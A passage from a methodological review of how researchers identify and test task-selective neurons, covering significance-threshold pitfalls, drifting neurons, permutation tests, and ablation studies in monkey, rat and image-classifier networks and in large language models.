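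*Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that does not require the axes for different variables to be at right angles. The method splits the activity into parts that each vary with one variable or combination of variables, then looks for weighted sums of neurons that recover each part from the full activity. Kobak and colleagues applied it to 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that compared two vibrations. It separated stimulus from decision almost completely, even though many single neurons mixed the two. In that experiment, each of the six frequencies of the first vibration occurred with both decisions. In the motion task, correct trials always pair the motion with a saccade in the same direction, so half the combinations needed to split the activity are missing. Kobak and colleagues also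 caution that such sums are not guaranteed to separate the variables.

In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) account for correlations between variables one neuron at a time. They recorded from the hippocampus of freely exploring mice, whose speed, position and other behaviour are closely related. Of the recorded neurons, 25.8% were selective for at least one of 17 variables, and 19.0% of these selective neurons initially appeared selective for two or more. Accounting for the correlations reclassified a large fraction of the apparently mixed neurons.

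Their correction relies partly on conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a variable adds about a neuron's activity once another variable is known. If the monkey makes no mistakes, the invented saccade neuron carries one bit about motion and one bit about the saccade in the motion task. Motion adds nothing once the saccade is known, and the saccade adds nothing once motion is known, because motion determines it. The measure therefore cannot show which variable the neuron encodes. It would work better for a neuron that responds differently to weak, medium and strong motion, because motion can then add as much as 1.58 bits beyond the saccade.

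Pospelov and colleagues use rules fixed in advance to choose between some near-duplicate variables. For example, a locomotor state such as walking takes precedence over speed. A rule that put saccades before motion would label the invented neuron correctly, but it would mislabel a neuron that encodes only the direction of motion as a saccade neuron.

### Other analyses of the same recordings

Three other analyses of these recordings examined how strongly the population represents irrelevant features. None of them provides a corrected count of task-selective neurons.

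Aoi and colleagues included choice in their model and allowed each variable to have several directions of activity, which could appear at different times. They could decode each feature even when it was irrelevant. The decoded values were slightly closer to zero when a feature was irrelevant, which they interpret as a sign of some gating. This fits the small reduction that Mante and colleagues saw, but the blob network's gating removes the irrelevant feature almost completely.

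In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) compared models of how the recorded activity could arise. In one model, motion and colour entered the population in the same way in both tasks, and only the interactions within the population changed. In another, the interactions stayed fixed and the inputs changed. These two models fitted the recordings about equally well, and a model in which neither could change did much worse. The input changes in the second model were subtle but sufficient to account for the selection of relevant evidence. A nearly stable representation of irrelevant features therefore does not rule out context acting on the inputs.

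Langdon and Engel found much clearer suppression. They fitted a small circuit to the recordings, with nodes that stand for the contexts, features and choices, and connections that let these variables influence one another. Irrelevant features were significantly weaker in both monkeys, and Langdon and Engel report that a correlation with choice did not account for this. When they set the connections to zero, most of the suppression disappeared, much as in the analysis by Mante and colleagues. The directions found with connections explained 11.0% of the variance in monkey A and 7.0% in monkey F. Without connections, the figures were 0.6% and 1.1%.

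The same recordings therefore contain directions along which irrelevant features are suppressed and others along which they are not. To find out which directions matter for behaviour, Langdon and Engel looked at trials on which the two features favoured opposite targets. The irrelevant feature was less suppressed when the monkey made a mistake, as expected if failed suppression causes errors. But on those trials a mistake is also a saccade towards the target that the irrelevant feature favours, so any saccade signal in the measurement would also make that feature look stronger on error trials.

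## Significance thresholds and false positives

Regression slopes can take any value, so counting selective units requires a cutoff for deciding which units qualify. Researchers usually call a slope significant if its t-value, the slope divided by its standard error, is further from zero than about 2. Under a rule like the one Flesch and colleagues applied to the monkey recordings, a unit is task-selective if the relevant feature of one task has a significant slope and no other predictor does.

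### Treating a missed effect as no effect

The weak part of the rule is the condition that "nothing else does", because a significance test limits how often a slope of zero passes but not how often a nonzero slope fails. The rate of those failures depends on the size of the slope, the noise and the number of trials.

The tests can classify a unit as task-selective even if it responds to nothing. If the four tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability that a given slope of such a unit is the only significant one is 0.05 × 0.95³, or 4.3%. Two of the four slopes belong to relevant features, so the tests classify 8.6% of these units as task-selective.

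Units that respond to both relevant features are a bigger problem. Suppose a unit follows x under cue A and y under cue B equally strongly, and the test detects each slope half the time. It will then detect both slopes in a quarter of such units, neither in a quarter, and exactly one in half. The table shows how many units pass the full rule, which also requires the two irrelevant slopes to stay below the threshold.

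| Chance of detecting a real slope | Units with one relevant slope that pass | Units with two equal relevant slopes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 80% | 69% | 29% |
| 95% | 82% | 8.6% |

When the chance of detection is 50%, a population of purely selective units and a population of evenly mixed units give the same count of apparently selective units. When the chance is lower, the mixed population looks more selective.

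Correcting for the number of tests makes unresponsive units less likely to pass as selective, but it can make mixed units more likely to pass. Dividing the 5% threshold by four lowers the pass rate for unresponsive units from 8.6% to 2.4%. But a slope that had an 80% chance of being detected now has only a 62% chance, and the share of evenly mixed units that pass as selective rises from 29% to 46%.

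### Neurons that drift

These calculations assume that trials are independent. Neurons often drift over a session, and then the false-positive rate can be far above 5%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined this problem in research on how animals learn from rewards. According to a popular theory, an animal choosing between two actions keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect from each, called the action value. After every trial it updates the value of the action it chose:

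new value = old value + α·(reward − old value)

Several prominent studies reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values. The usual evidence was a significant regression slope for exactly one of the two action values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a learning rate of α = 0.1 in sessions of four blocks, each with its own reward probabilities. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed one of the action values. The standard regression labelled 42% of them as action-value neurons and missed most of the others because spike counts are noisy. They then simulated 20,000 neurons unrelated to the task, whose firing rates began at 2.5 spikes per second and drifted by a small random amount on every trial. The regression also labelled 42% of these as action-value neurons, although only 9.5% should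 have exactly one significant action-value coefficient by chance.

The test fails because the firing rate and the action value both change slowly, so neighbouring trials largely repeat the same information. The standard error is too small because its formula assumes that trials are independent. For example, if two long, unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring trials, and that correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further trial, the regression slopes vary about three times as much as the standard error implies, and about half of them have a t-value beyond 2. The problem disappears if either series varies independently from trial to trial. In a cued task, drift can therefore look like an effect of the cue when the tasks come in long blocks, but it should rarely look like an effect of a stimulus that changes at random on every trial.

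Collecting more data doesn't reduce the share of false positives, which did not fall when Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks. They also regressed real recordings on simulated action values that could have no connection to the recordings, and still found many "action-value neurons".

| Neurons | Connected to the action values? | Labelled as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
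| Simulated, following one action value | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | No | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex | No | 36% |
| Rat auditory cortex, under anaesthesia | No | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia | No | 43% |

Their remedy is a permutation test. A neuron that represents action values should match the values from its own session better than those from sessions on other days. The test has three steps:

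1. Regress the neuron's spike counts on the action values from its own session.
2. Repeat the regression with the action values from every other session, which gives a distribution of t-values for that neuron when there is no real connection.
3. Call the neuron significant only if the t-value from its own session lies in the outer 5% of that distribution.

For neurons that drift, the resulting threshold is well above 2. With this threshold, the test labelled about 10% of the random-drift neurons as action-value neurons, as expected by chance. It also found fewer of the true action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%.

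Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats, a group of structures that includes the striatum. With a 1% threshold, 32% of the neurons counted as action-value neurons under the standard regression and 3.6% under the permutation test. Chance alone would give about 2%. They conclude that the existing evidence fails to show action values in the striatum, not that the striatum lacks them.

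### Neurons that follow the choice

Removing the drift does not solve the problem of missed effects. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed this with a learner that never computes action values. It adjusts a single number that sets its policy, the probability of choosing one action over the other. They simulated neurons whose activity follows this probability and regressed that activity on the action values a researcher would infer from the learner's choices.

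The policy goes up with one action value and down with the other, so all of these neurons are related to both. But the regression found a significant slope for both values in only 14% of them. In 38% it found exactly one, and the standard rule labels those as action-value neurons. Adding the learner's actual choice as a predictor reduced that share only to 36%.

One proposed test looks for two effects instead of relying on the absence of one. It uses the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities as predictors, in an experiment that mixes the probabilities at random from trial to trial. A policy neuron's activity should vary only with the difference, while the activity of a neuron that represents one action value should vary with both. The test therefore classifies a neuron as an action-value neuron only if both slopes are significant. It identified 32% of the action-value neurons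 and mislabelled 5% of the policy neurons as action-value neurons.

The same idea would work for cued tasks, with the slopes for the two relevant features in place of the action values. However, passing the test would show only that the two slopes differ in size, which is less than the word "selective" suggests. A neuron with slopes of 1 and 0.5 would pass, for example, because the sum and difference of its slopes are both nonzero.

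### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. They first checked the false-positive rates of several tests on simulated neurons. They counted a neuron as selective if it had a significant slope for at least one of the two action values, with a chance level of 5%. More than 10% of the unrelated neurons passed an ordinary t-test, compared with about 5% for each of four tests based on surrogate data. These four were the permutation test across sessions, a test using simulated behaviour, and two tests that scrambled each neuron's activity while preserving its slow fluctuations.

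On the real recordings, three of the four surrogate tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth test, which permuted sessions, found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test was too strict for their experiment. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the action values in one session resembled those in another, or their mirror image. A neuron that truly followed its own session's values would therefore also match the values from many other sessions.

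Shin and colleagues give a good answer to the argument about drift, though their simulated check was fairly lenient. The simulation matched the correlation between neighbouring trials in their neurons, which averaged 0.19. But its drift keeps 80% of its value from one trial to the next, so only about 1% remains after 20 trials, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were most concerned about drift over tens of trials. The surrogate tests depend less on this simulation because, for the real recordings, they take the slow fluctuations from the data.

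The reply gives much less support to the idea of a separate class of action-value neurons. In every area, at most 22.7% of the neurons that responded to an action value responded to neither the sum nor the difference of the two values. Shin and colleagues suggest that the neurons may have random mixed selectivity, with weights that vary continuously from cell to cell. Information about action values can therefore be widespread even if few neurons are devoted to it.

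### Networks without noise

The blob network's activity does not vary from one repeat to the next, so the residual comes entirely from the regression's misfit, due to sources such as a missing cue term. The t-value therefore does not measure how much a slope would vary between samples.

A significance threshold has no fixed meaning here because repeating the same data raises the t-values. Suppose a researcher runs each of the 50 conditions four times. The network produces the same 50 numbers each time, so the repeats add no information and the slopes stay the same. But the standard error formula now uses 200 observations, so every t-value grows by a factor of √(195/45), or 2.08. The unit with activity 2 + 0.2x under cue A and zero under cue B had a t-value of 1.3 and was classed as non-selective. With four copies of the data, its t-value is 2.8 and it passes. With about 350 copies, even a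 slope with an original t-value of 0.1 would pass.

At the other extreme, a unit that the model fits perfectly has no residual. The standard error of its slope is zero, so any nonzero slope, however small, has an infinite t-value.

A significance test makes more sense when the inputs are a sample from a larger set. Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, so a researcher may reasonably ask whether a correlation would hold for other prompts. The answer depends on how many independent prompts the sample contains.

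### A language model with nearly 5,000 selective neurons

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 planning problems, 130 of each of eight types. They estimated two difficulty scores for each problem from the pattern of right and wrong answers. One score reflects how hard it is to work out the immediate effects of actions, and the other reflects how hard it is to work out which situations are reachable. They then looked for neurons related to each score in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model.

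The researchers calculated the correlation between each score and the activity of each of the layer's 5,120 neurons. They called a neuron selective for a score if its correlation with that score was significant and larger in magnitude than its correlation with the other. To allow for the thousands of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the neurons that pass. They found 2,643 neurons selective for the first score and 2,317 for the second, together 97% of the layer.

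With 1,040 problems, a correlation of about 0.06 passes an ordinary 5% test, although it accounts for less than 0.4% of a neuron's variance. The rule also assigns a neuron to one side even if its two correlations are 0.30 and 0.29. The number of selective neurons is therefore very weak evidence of how strongly any of them prefers one score.

The 1,040 problems are not independent observations, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Each difficulty score consists of a baseline shared by all 130 problems of a type plus an adjustment for the individual problem. If the baselines accounted for all the variation, there would be only eight independent values, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be significant. A neuron that responded to the wording of one type of question could easily correlate with both scores, and correcting for the number of neurons does not address this.

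Huang and colleagues drew modest conclusions from the count, describing selectivity as widespread and their analysis as correlational and exploratory. They also tested whether the 50 most selective neurons for each score could predict that score on a type of problem left out of the training data. These neurons did worse than the full layer (mean squared error of 1.53 against 1.25 for the first score and 4.75 against 4.18 for the second), so the information was not concentrated in a few specialised neurons.

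An earlier version of the analysis found the opposite: the 50 neurons predicted better than the full layer. That version did not document whether the neurons were selected without using the problems later used for testing. If those problems were used in the selection, the test was biased in favour of the selected neurons. The newer version reselects the neurons each time without the held-out problem type. It also uses a different layer, so the selection procedure may not explain the whole reversal.

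The lack of overlap between the two groups of 50 is not evidence for partly separate representations. The rule makes overlap impossible, since no neuron can have its larger correlation with both scores. The paper acknowledges this in one passage but treats the lack of overlap as evidence in another.

The held-out errors are more informative than the count. Averaged over the two scores, the full layer's error was about a third lower than that of a baseline that used only the type of problem. The error for the selected neurons, about 1% of the layer for each score, was about a fifth lower than the baseline's.

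### Reporting sizes instead of labels

A researcher who wants to claim that a neuron ignores a feature can decide in advance what range of slopes around zero is negligible. The neuron qualifies only if the whole confidence interval for its slope lies within that range. If the interval is too wide, the neuron remains unclassified instead of counting as selective. In a noise-free network the slopes are exact, so the researcher can report the number of selective neurons at several tolerances, such as an irrelevant slope below 5, 10 or 20% of the relevant one.

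Some questions about selectivity can be answered without classifying individual neurons. Shin and colleagues plotted every neuron's slope for the left action value against its slope for the right one, including neurons with no significant slope. Neurons that follow one value lie near an axis of the plot, and neurons that follow the sum or difference lie near a diagonal. Multiplying each neuron's angle by four moves all the axes to 0° and all the diagonals to 180°, so the average direction shows which kind of coding dominates. In five of the eight rat brain areas, the average direction pointed significantly towards the diagonals.

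Noise can also distort such a plot. In that experiment, a high value on one side usually meant a low value on the other. In a regression with only those two predictors, the errors in the two slopes would therefore tend to have the same sign, which pushes neurons towards the diagonal that represents the sum of the values. A graded measure must therefore still be compared with what chance would produce.

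*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) derives the probability of a neuron reaching a given selectivity score by chance. The study tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on hospital records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. The score measures how unusual a neuron's association with a concept is among all the neurons, then divides this by the total for all concepts, so a neuron associated with only one concept scores 1. If there are C concepts and no real preferences, a score of at least s occurs with probability (1 − s)^(C−1).

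The highest score Knauer and Rodner report is 0.73. The significance of that score depends on the number of concepts. Chance would produce a score that high 27% of the time with two concepts, but less than once in 100,000 times with ten. After correcting for the number of neurons and concepts, they found a significant result in two of their four prediction tasks. Their formula assumes that the associations are independent, which they note may not hold for neurons in related layers or for overlapping diagnoses.

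### Comparing with shuffled and untrained networks

Simulating the chance distribution avoids the need for a formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the entire analysis on networks that cannot contain the effect. The title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon and, without correcting for multiple tests, found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. If B comparison networks produce K results at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

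p = (1 + K)/(B + 1)

With 20 comparison networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

Shuffling the labels tests whether activity has any relation to them, while comparing with untrained networks tests whether training produced that relation. The paper illustrates the difference with BERT, an early language model. Using the activity in any of its layers, simple classifiers could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than by guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers that used 100 copies of the model with random weights. Layers with random weights evidently preserve enough information about the words to classify the reviews.

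The blob network needs both comparisons. Its random starting weights already make some units silent under one cue, and random pixel weights give units slopes for x and y. Shuffling the 50 conditions would destroy these relations, so an untrained unit could look significant against the shuffled data. Only a comparison with untrained networks shows how many selective units training added. A researcher would count the selective units in, say, 100 untrained networks and see where the trained network's count falls among them, using the same rule for every network.

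The count also varies from one training run to the next. The 100 hidden units in a network share the same training trials and jointly reduce the same error, so they are not 100 independent observations. In 2023, Flesch and colleagues trained 50 networks on each schedule, which gives 5,000 hidden units per schedule. If 20% are selective and we treat all the units as independent, the standard error of that share is about 0.6 percentage points. But if the share varied between networks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the mean would be 1.4 points. The precision of the average therefore depends on the number of networks rather than the number of units, and the spread between networks shows how much a count from a single network can be trusted.

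## Removing selective units to test whether they matter

A unit can be perfectly selective and have no effect on the network's answers. Suppose a hidden unit in the blob network follows x under cue A and is silent under cue B, but its weight to the output is zero. It meets both the silence and regression criteria, yet removing it would not change any of the network's 50 answers. All the criteria so far describe only how a unit's activity correlates with the task.

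Ablation tests whether the network uses a unit. The researcher sets the activity of chosen units to zero, leaves the weights unchanged, runs the same inputs again and sees which answers change. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often skip such checks. From a picture of what excites a neuron, researchers may wrongly assume that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task or that it is typical of its network.

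### Silencing each kind of unit in the blob network

In 2022, Flesch and colleagues used the silence criterion to sort the units in each trained network, then set either all the task-selective units or all the task-agnostic ones to zero. Removing the agnostic units did not lower the rich networks' accuracy, but removing the selective units reduced it to about 70%, roughly what the diagonal boundary gives.

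The gating theory predicts this drop. The agnostic units follow the diagonal, so without the selective units the output can only follow x + y. But other kinds of damage could also reduce accuracy to around 70%, so comparing accuracy across trial types is a better check. The table shows the expected accuracy for two kinds of damaged network, leaving out blobs with a coordinate of zero.

| Damaged network | Congruent trials | Incongruent trials | All trials |
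|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the diagonal | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the selective units hurt performance on incongruent trials but not on congruent ones, which matches the first row.

Flesch and colleagues also found that removing the units selective for one task impaired only that task. This is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only task A and removing another harms only task B. The impairment is the informative part of the result, because the lack of harm to the other task follows from the silence criterion. A unit that is silent for every blob under cue B contributes nothing to task B, so setting it to zero cannot change any answer there, whether or not the network has been trained.

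The agnostic units may have contributed to the output even though accuracy stayed intact without them. Suppose they add 0.2(x + y) under both cues. For the whole network to output x under cue A, the selective units must then supply 0.8x − 0.2y. Removing the agnostic units leaves only the selective units' output, which still has the right sign whenever x is not zero. Accuracy on those blobs stays at 100%, although most of the estimates have changed and the average squared error has risen from 0 to 0.16. The same would be true of accuracy for any such contribution smaller than a third of (x + y).

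The two groups also differed in size. In a rich network with 60% selective units, the selective group is nearly twice as large as the agnostic one, so removing it does more damage simply because more units are lost. Flesch and colleagues do not describe removing random groups of the same size in their methods. The lazy networks provide a partial control, since the effect of removal there did not depend substantially on which kind of unit was removed. Lazy networks rely on cancellation across the whole layer, so removing any large group disrupts that cancellation.

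The sizes of the output weights gave Flesch and colleagues further evidence that the rich networks relied mostly on their selective units. This evidence is weaker than that from removing units, because a unit's influence is its output weight multiplied by its activity. If we halve all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit (including its bias) and double its output weight, the network's outputs stay the same, but the unit looks twice as important when judged by its output weight.

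The problem is less serious in the rich networks. Training in small steps hardly changes the difference between a unit's squared output weight and the sum of its squared incoming weights, as in the networks that Jarvis and colleagues analysed. Both quantities start small in the rich regime, so a unit that ends up with a large output weight must also have large incoming weights.

### The dispute over class-selective units

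Researchers who study image classifiers had already argued about whether selective units matter. Their networks sort photographs into classes, and a "unit" is usually a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. A common measure of a unit's class selectivity is

selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and b is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

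Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy would fall. They suggested that studying highly selective units might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this finding but also measured accuracy for each class separately.

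One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The overall drop is small because it is averaged over all 365 classes. An average loss of 0.2 points corresponds to a net loss of 73 points summed across classes, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

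For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since each class had only 200 test images. If removing a unit changed the outcome for 5% of images, as often for the better as for the worse, the largest loss in any class would be nearly 5 points by chance. Most of the losses that Zhou and colleagues found are too large to explain this way. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class, even though selectivity did not predict a larger overall loss.

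Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that the most damaged class was not always the one for which the unit was selective. They also raise a more basic objection. Removing a unit shows what happens to a network that learned to work with that unit, but not whether it had to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, they changed what the networks were trained to minimise:

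loss = classification error − α·(average class selectivity)

With a negative α, selectivity increases the loss, so training suppresses it, whereas a positive α encourages it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each value of α.

- In one network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%.
- In another, trained on the ten-class collection CIFAR10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, cost only about 2%.
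- Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and data set they tried.

The penalty might only spread a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective weighted sums of units, and found that suppressing selectivity in single units also reduced it in these sums. They concluded that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

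This does not overturn what Zhou and colleagues found, because a network that has learned to recognise bedrooms with the help of a bed unit may depend on that unit even if another network could learn to manage without one. A unit that tells many classes apart can also have a low selectivity score, so a low score does not mean that a unit carries little information. Similarly, lazy networks solve the blob task without organising their units around the two tasks.

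### Copies, averages and unnatural activity

Leavitt and Morcos warn that removing one unit may have little effect because other units do the same job. According to their review, Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance when they removed units one at a time, but found signs that it was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Because the units were chosen for how much their removal reduced accuracy, these drops are close to a worst case and do not show what a typical group of selective units contributes.

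Researchers cannot test every group of units, because a layer of 100 units contains 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten. They have to choose groups by some criterion or remove a direction of the whole population's activity instead.

The result of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activity. In the two-unit blob network, one unit has an activity of 1 + 0.4x under cue A, and the output has a constant of −2.5. That unit can be split into two identical copies, each with an output weight of 1.25, half the original. The researcher can then set a copy to zero or to its average activity under the current cue, which is 1 under cue A.

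| Removed units | Replacement | Output under cue A | Accuracy on task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | x | 100% |
| One copy | Zero | 0.5x − 1.25 | 60% |
| One copy | Average | 0.5x | 100% |
| Both copies | Zero | −2.5 | 60% |
| Both copies | Average | 0 | 60% |

The accuracies use Flesch and colleagues' rule, under which an estimate that is never above zero is right for 15 of the 25 blobs. Setting one copy to zero does as much damage as removing both, even though the other copy still carries all the information about x. The damage comes from losing the constant part of the activity, which the output's own constant had balanced. Replacing the copy with its average avoids this, but accuracy then doesn't fall, so a researcher might conclude that the unit does nothing. Only replacing both copies with their averages correctly shows what they contribute.

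The average has to come from the current task. The unit's average over both cues is 0.5, so using that value would activate the unit under cue B, where it is normally inactive, and could harm performance on a task that doesn't use it.

Combined accuracy can also hide a selective effect. If removing a group of units lowers accuracy on task A to 60% and leaves task B at 100%, the combined accuracy is 80%. A moderate loss on both tasks could produce the same 80%, but that would point to general damage instead of specialisation. Researchers therefore need to measure each task separately, just as Zhou and colleagues had to measure each class.

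### Selective neurons in language models

Researchers cannot check a language model's neurons on every input, so they pick out candidates and test them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

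Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues gave each neuron a score for each pair:

score = (activity for the original − activity for the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes per unit of the neuron's activity. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no effect on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. The score is a quick estimate of how much the preference would change if the researcher swapped the two activities. Selecting neurons by this score takes their effect into account, whereas the silence and regression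 criteria use only activity.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and tested them on the other 45 tasks. Zeroing a neuron can produce activity that never occurs in normal use, so they replaced each neuron's activity with its value for the other prompt in the pair. This keeps the values realistic, but it also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, which may do more damage than removing information. Using zeros or averages instead gave similar results.

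| Domain of the removed neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers it to 19%. Part of the same-domain effect also concerns variants of one skill. Nine of the formal tasks were arithmetic, and three of the eight language tasks tested whether words such as "this" and "those" matched their nouns.

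Neurons from other domains are a stricter control than random neurons because they are known to matter for something. The domains overlap somewhat, though. Han and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number that appear in either task's list. This overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them, which means that two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons when they are in the same domain and 6% when they are not. Chance would give only about 0.1%.

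Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which might account for the pattern. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Further checks on the similarity of the prompts also suggested that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the separation between kinds of reasoning.

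#### Units chosen as in brain imaging

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected units by activity alone, using a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the output of every transformer block, the repeated layer from which these models are built. They treated each value in that output as a unit and ranked the units by a t-value for the difference between the two conditions. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 outputs per block has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,311.

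The researchers set the selective units to zero in ten models. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of units chosen at random from the rest of each model, repeating the random draw three times. Five models that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" produced nonsense after losing the top 1% of selective units. When random units were removed instead, four of them gave the usual ending and the fifth changed the dog to a lamb. Removing even 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

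The random control shows that the damage does not come from removing just any 0.125% of the model. But the selected units could have been unusually active or had unusually large weights, and removing such units would disrupt the model more, whatever they represented. A fairer test would compare them with random units that are equally active.

The experiment also does not show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without them cannot process its instructions, so it fails any task presented in words. Among the language tests, scores fell much more for judging whether sentences were acceptable than for some tests of inference. Han and colleagues found a cleaner separation, since removing the language neurons they identified caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning.

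The method worked less well for reasoning and social tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding mental work by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. They looked for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four for social tasks.

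*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* found still less support, in 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random units, drawn 15 times per model. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the most active ones. Removing units selected with arithmetic also hurt social reasoning more than removing those selected with social stories.

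It is not clear why the least active units mattered so much. The output of a transformer block can be negative, so if "lowest activation" meant the most negative values instead of those nearest zero, setting these units to zero would be a large change. The selection of units used only ten stories of each kind for social reasoning, and only addition and subtraction for mathematics.

These experiments suggest that a difference in activity is a poor guide to which units a model needs for reasoning, although it works for the much broader contrast between sentences and non-words. Selecting neurons by their estimated effect works better. But the studies also used different models, tests and kinds of unit, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference in results.

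Some neurons relate to much narrower properties of text. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) removed neurons from the model Llama-3 that it had identified as important for a part of speech, and compared the effect with that of removing random neurons.

| Part of speech | Changed after removing key neurons | Changed after removing random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
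| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The key neurons clearly matter more than random ones. This comparison alone cannot show that they are specific to one part of speech, since removing the verb neurons might disrupt the processing of nouns just as much. Testing for specificity requires removing each category's neurons and measuring the effect on all the other categories, as Han and colleagues did with their domains.

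### Selectivity in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined how selectivity changes as models grow. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", which recur in independently trained models. To find them, they ran two models on the same text, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each had its highest correlation with the other.

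In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the formula predicts 7 to 15 times as many shared neurons. Their share of all neurons would fall to between 14 and 31% of its value in the smallest models. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent trend, so the growth does not come simply from having more neurons to compare.

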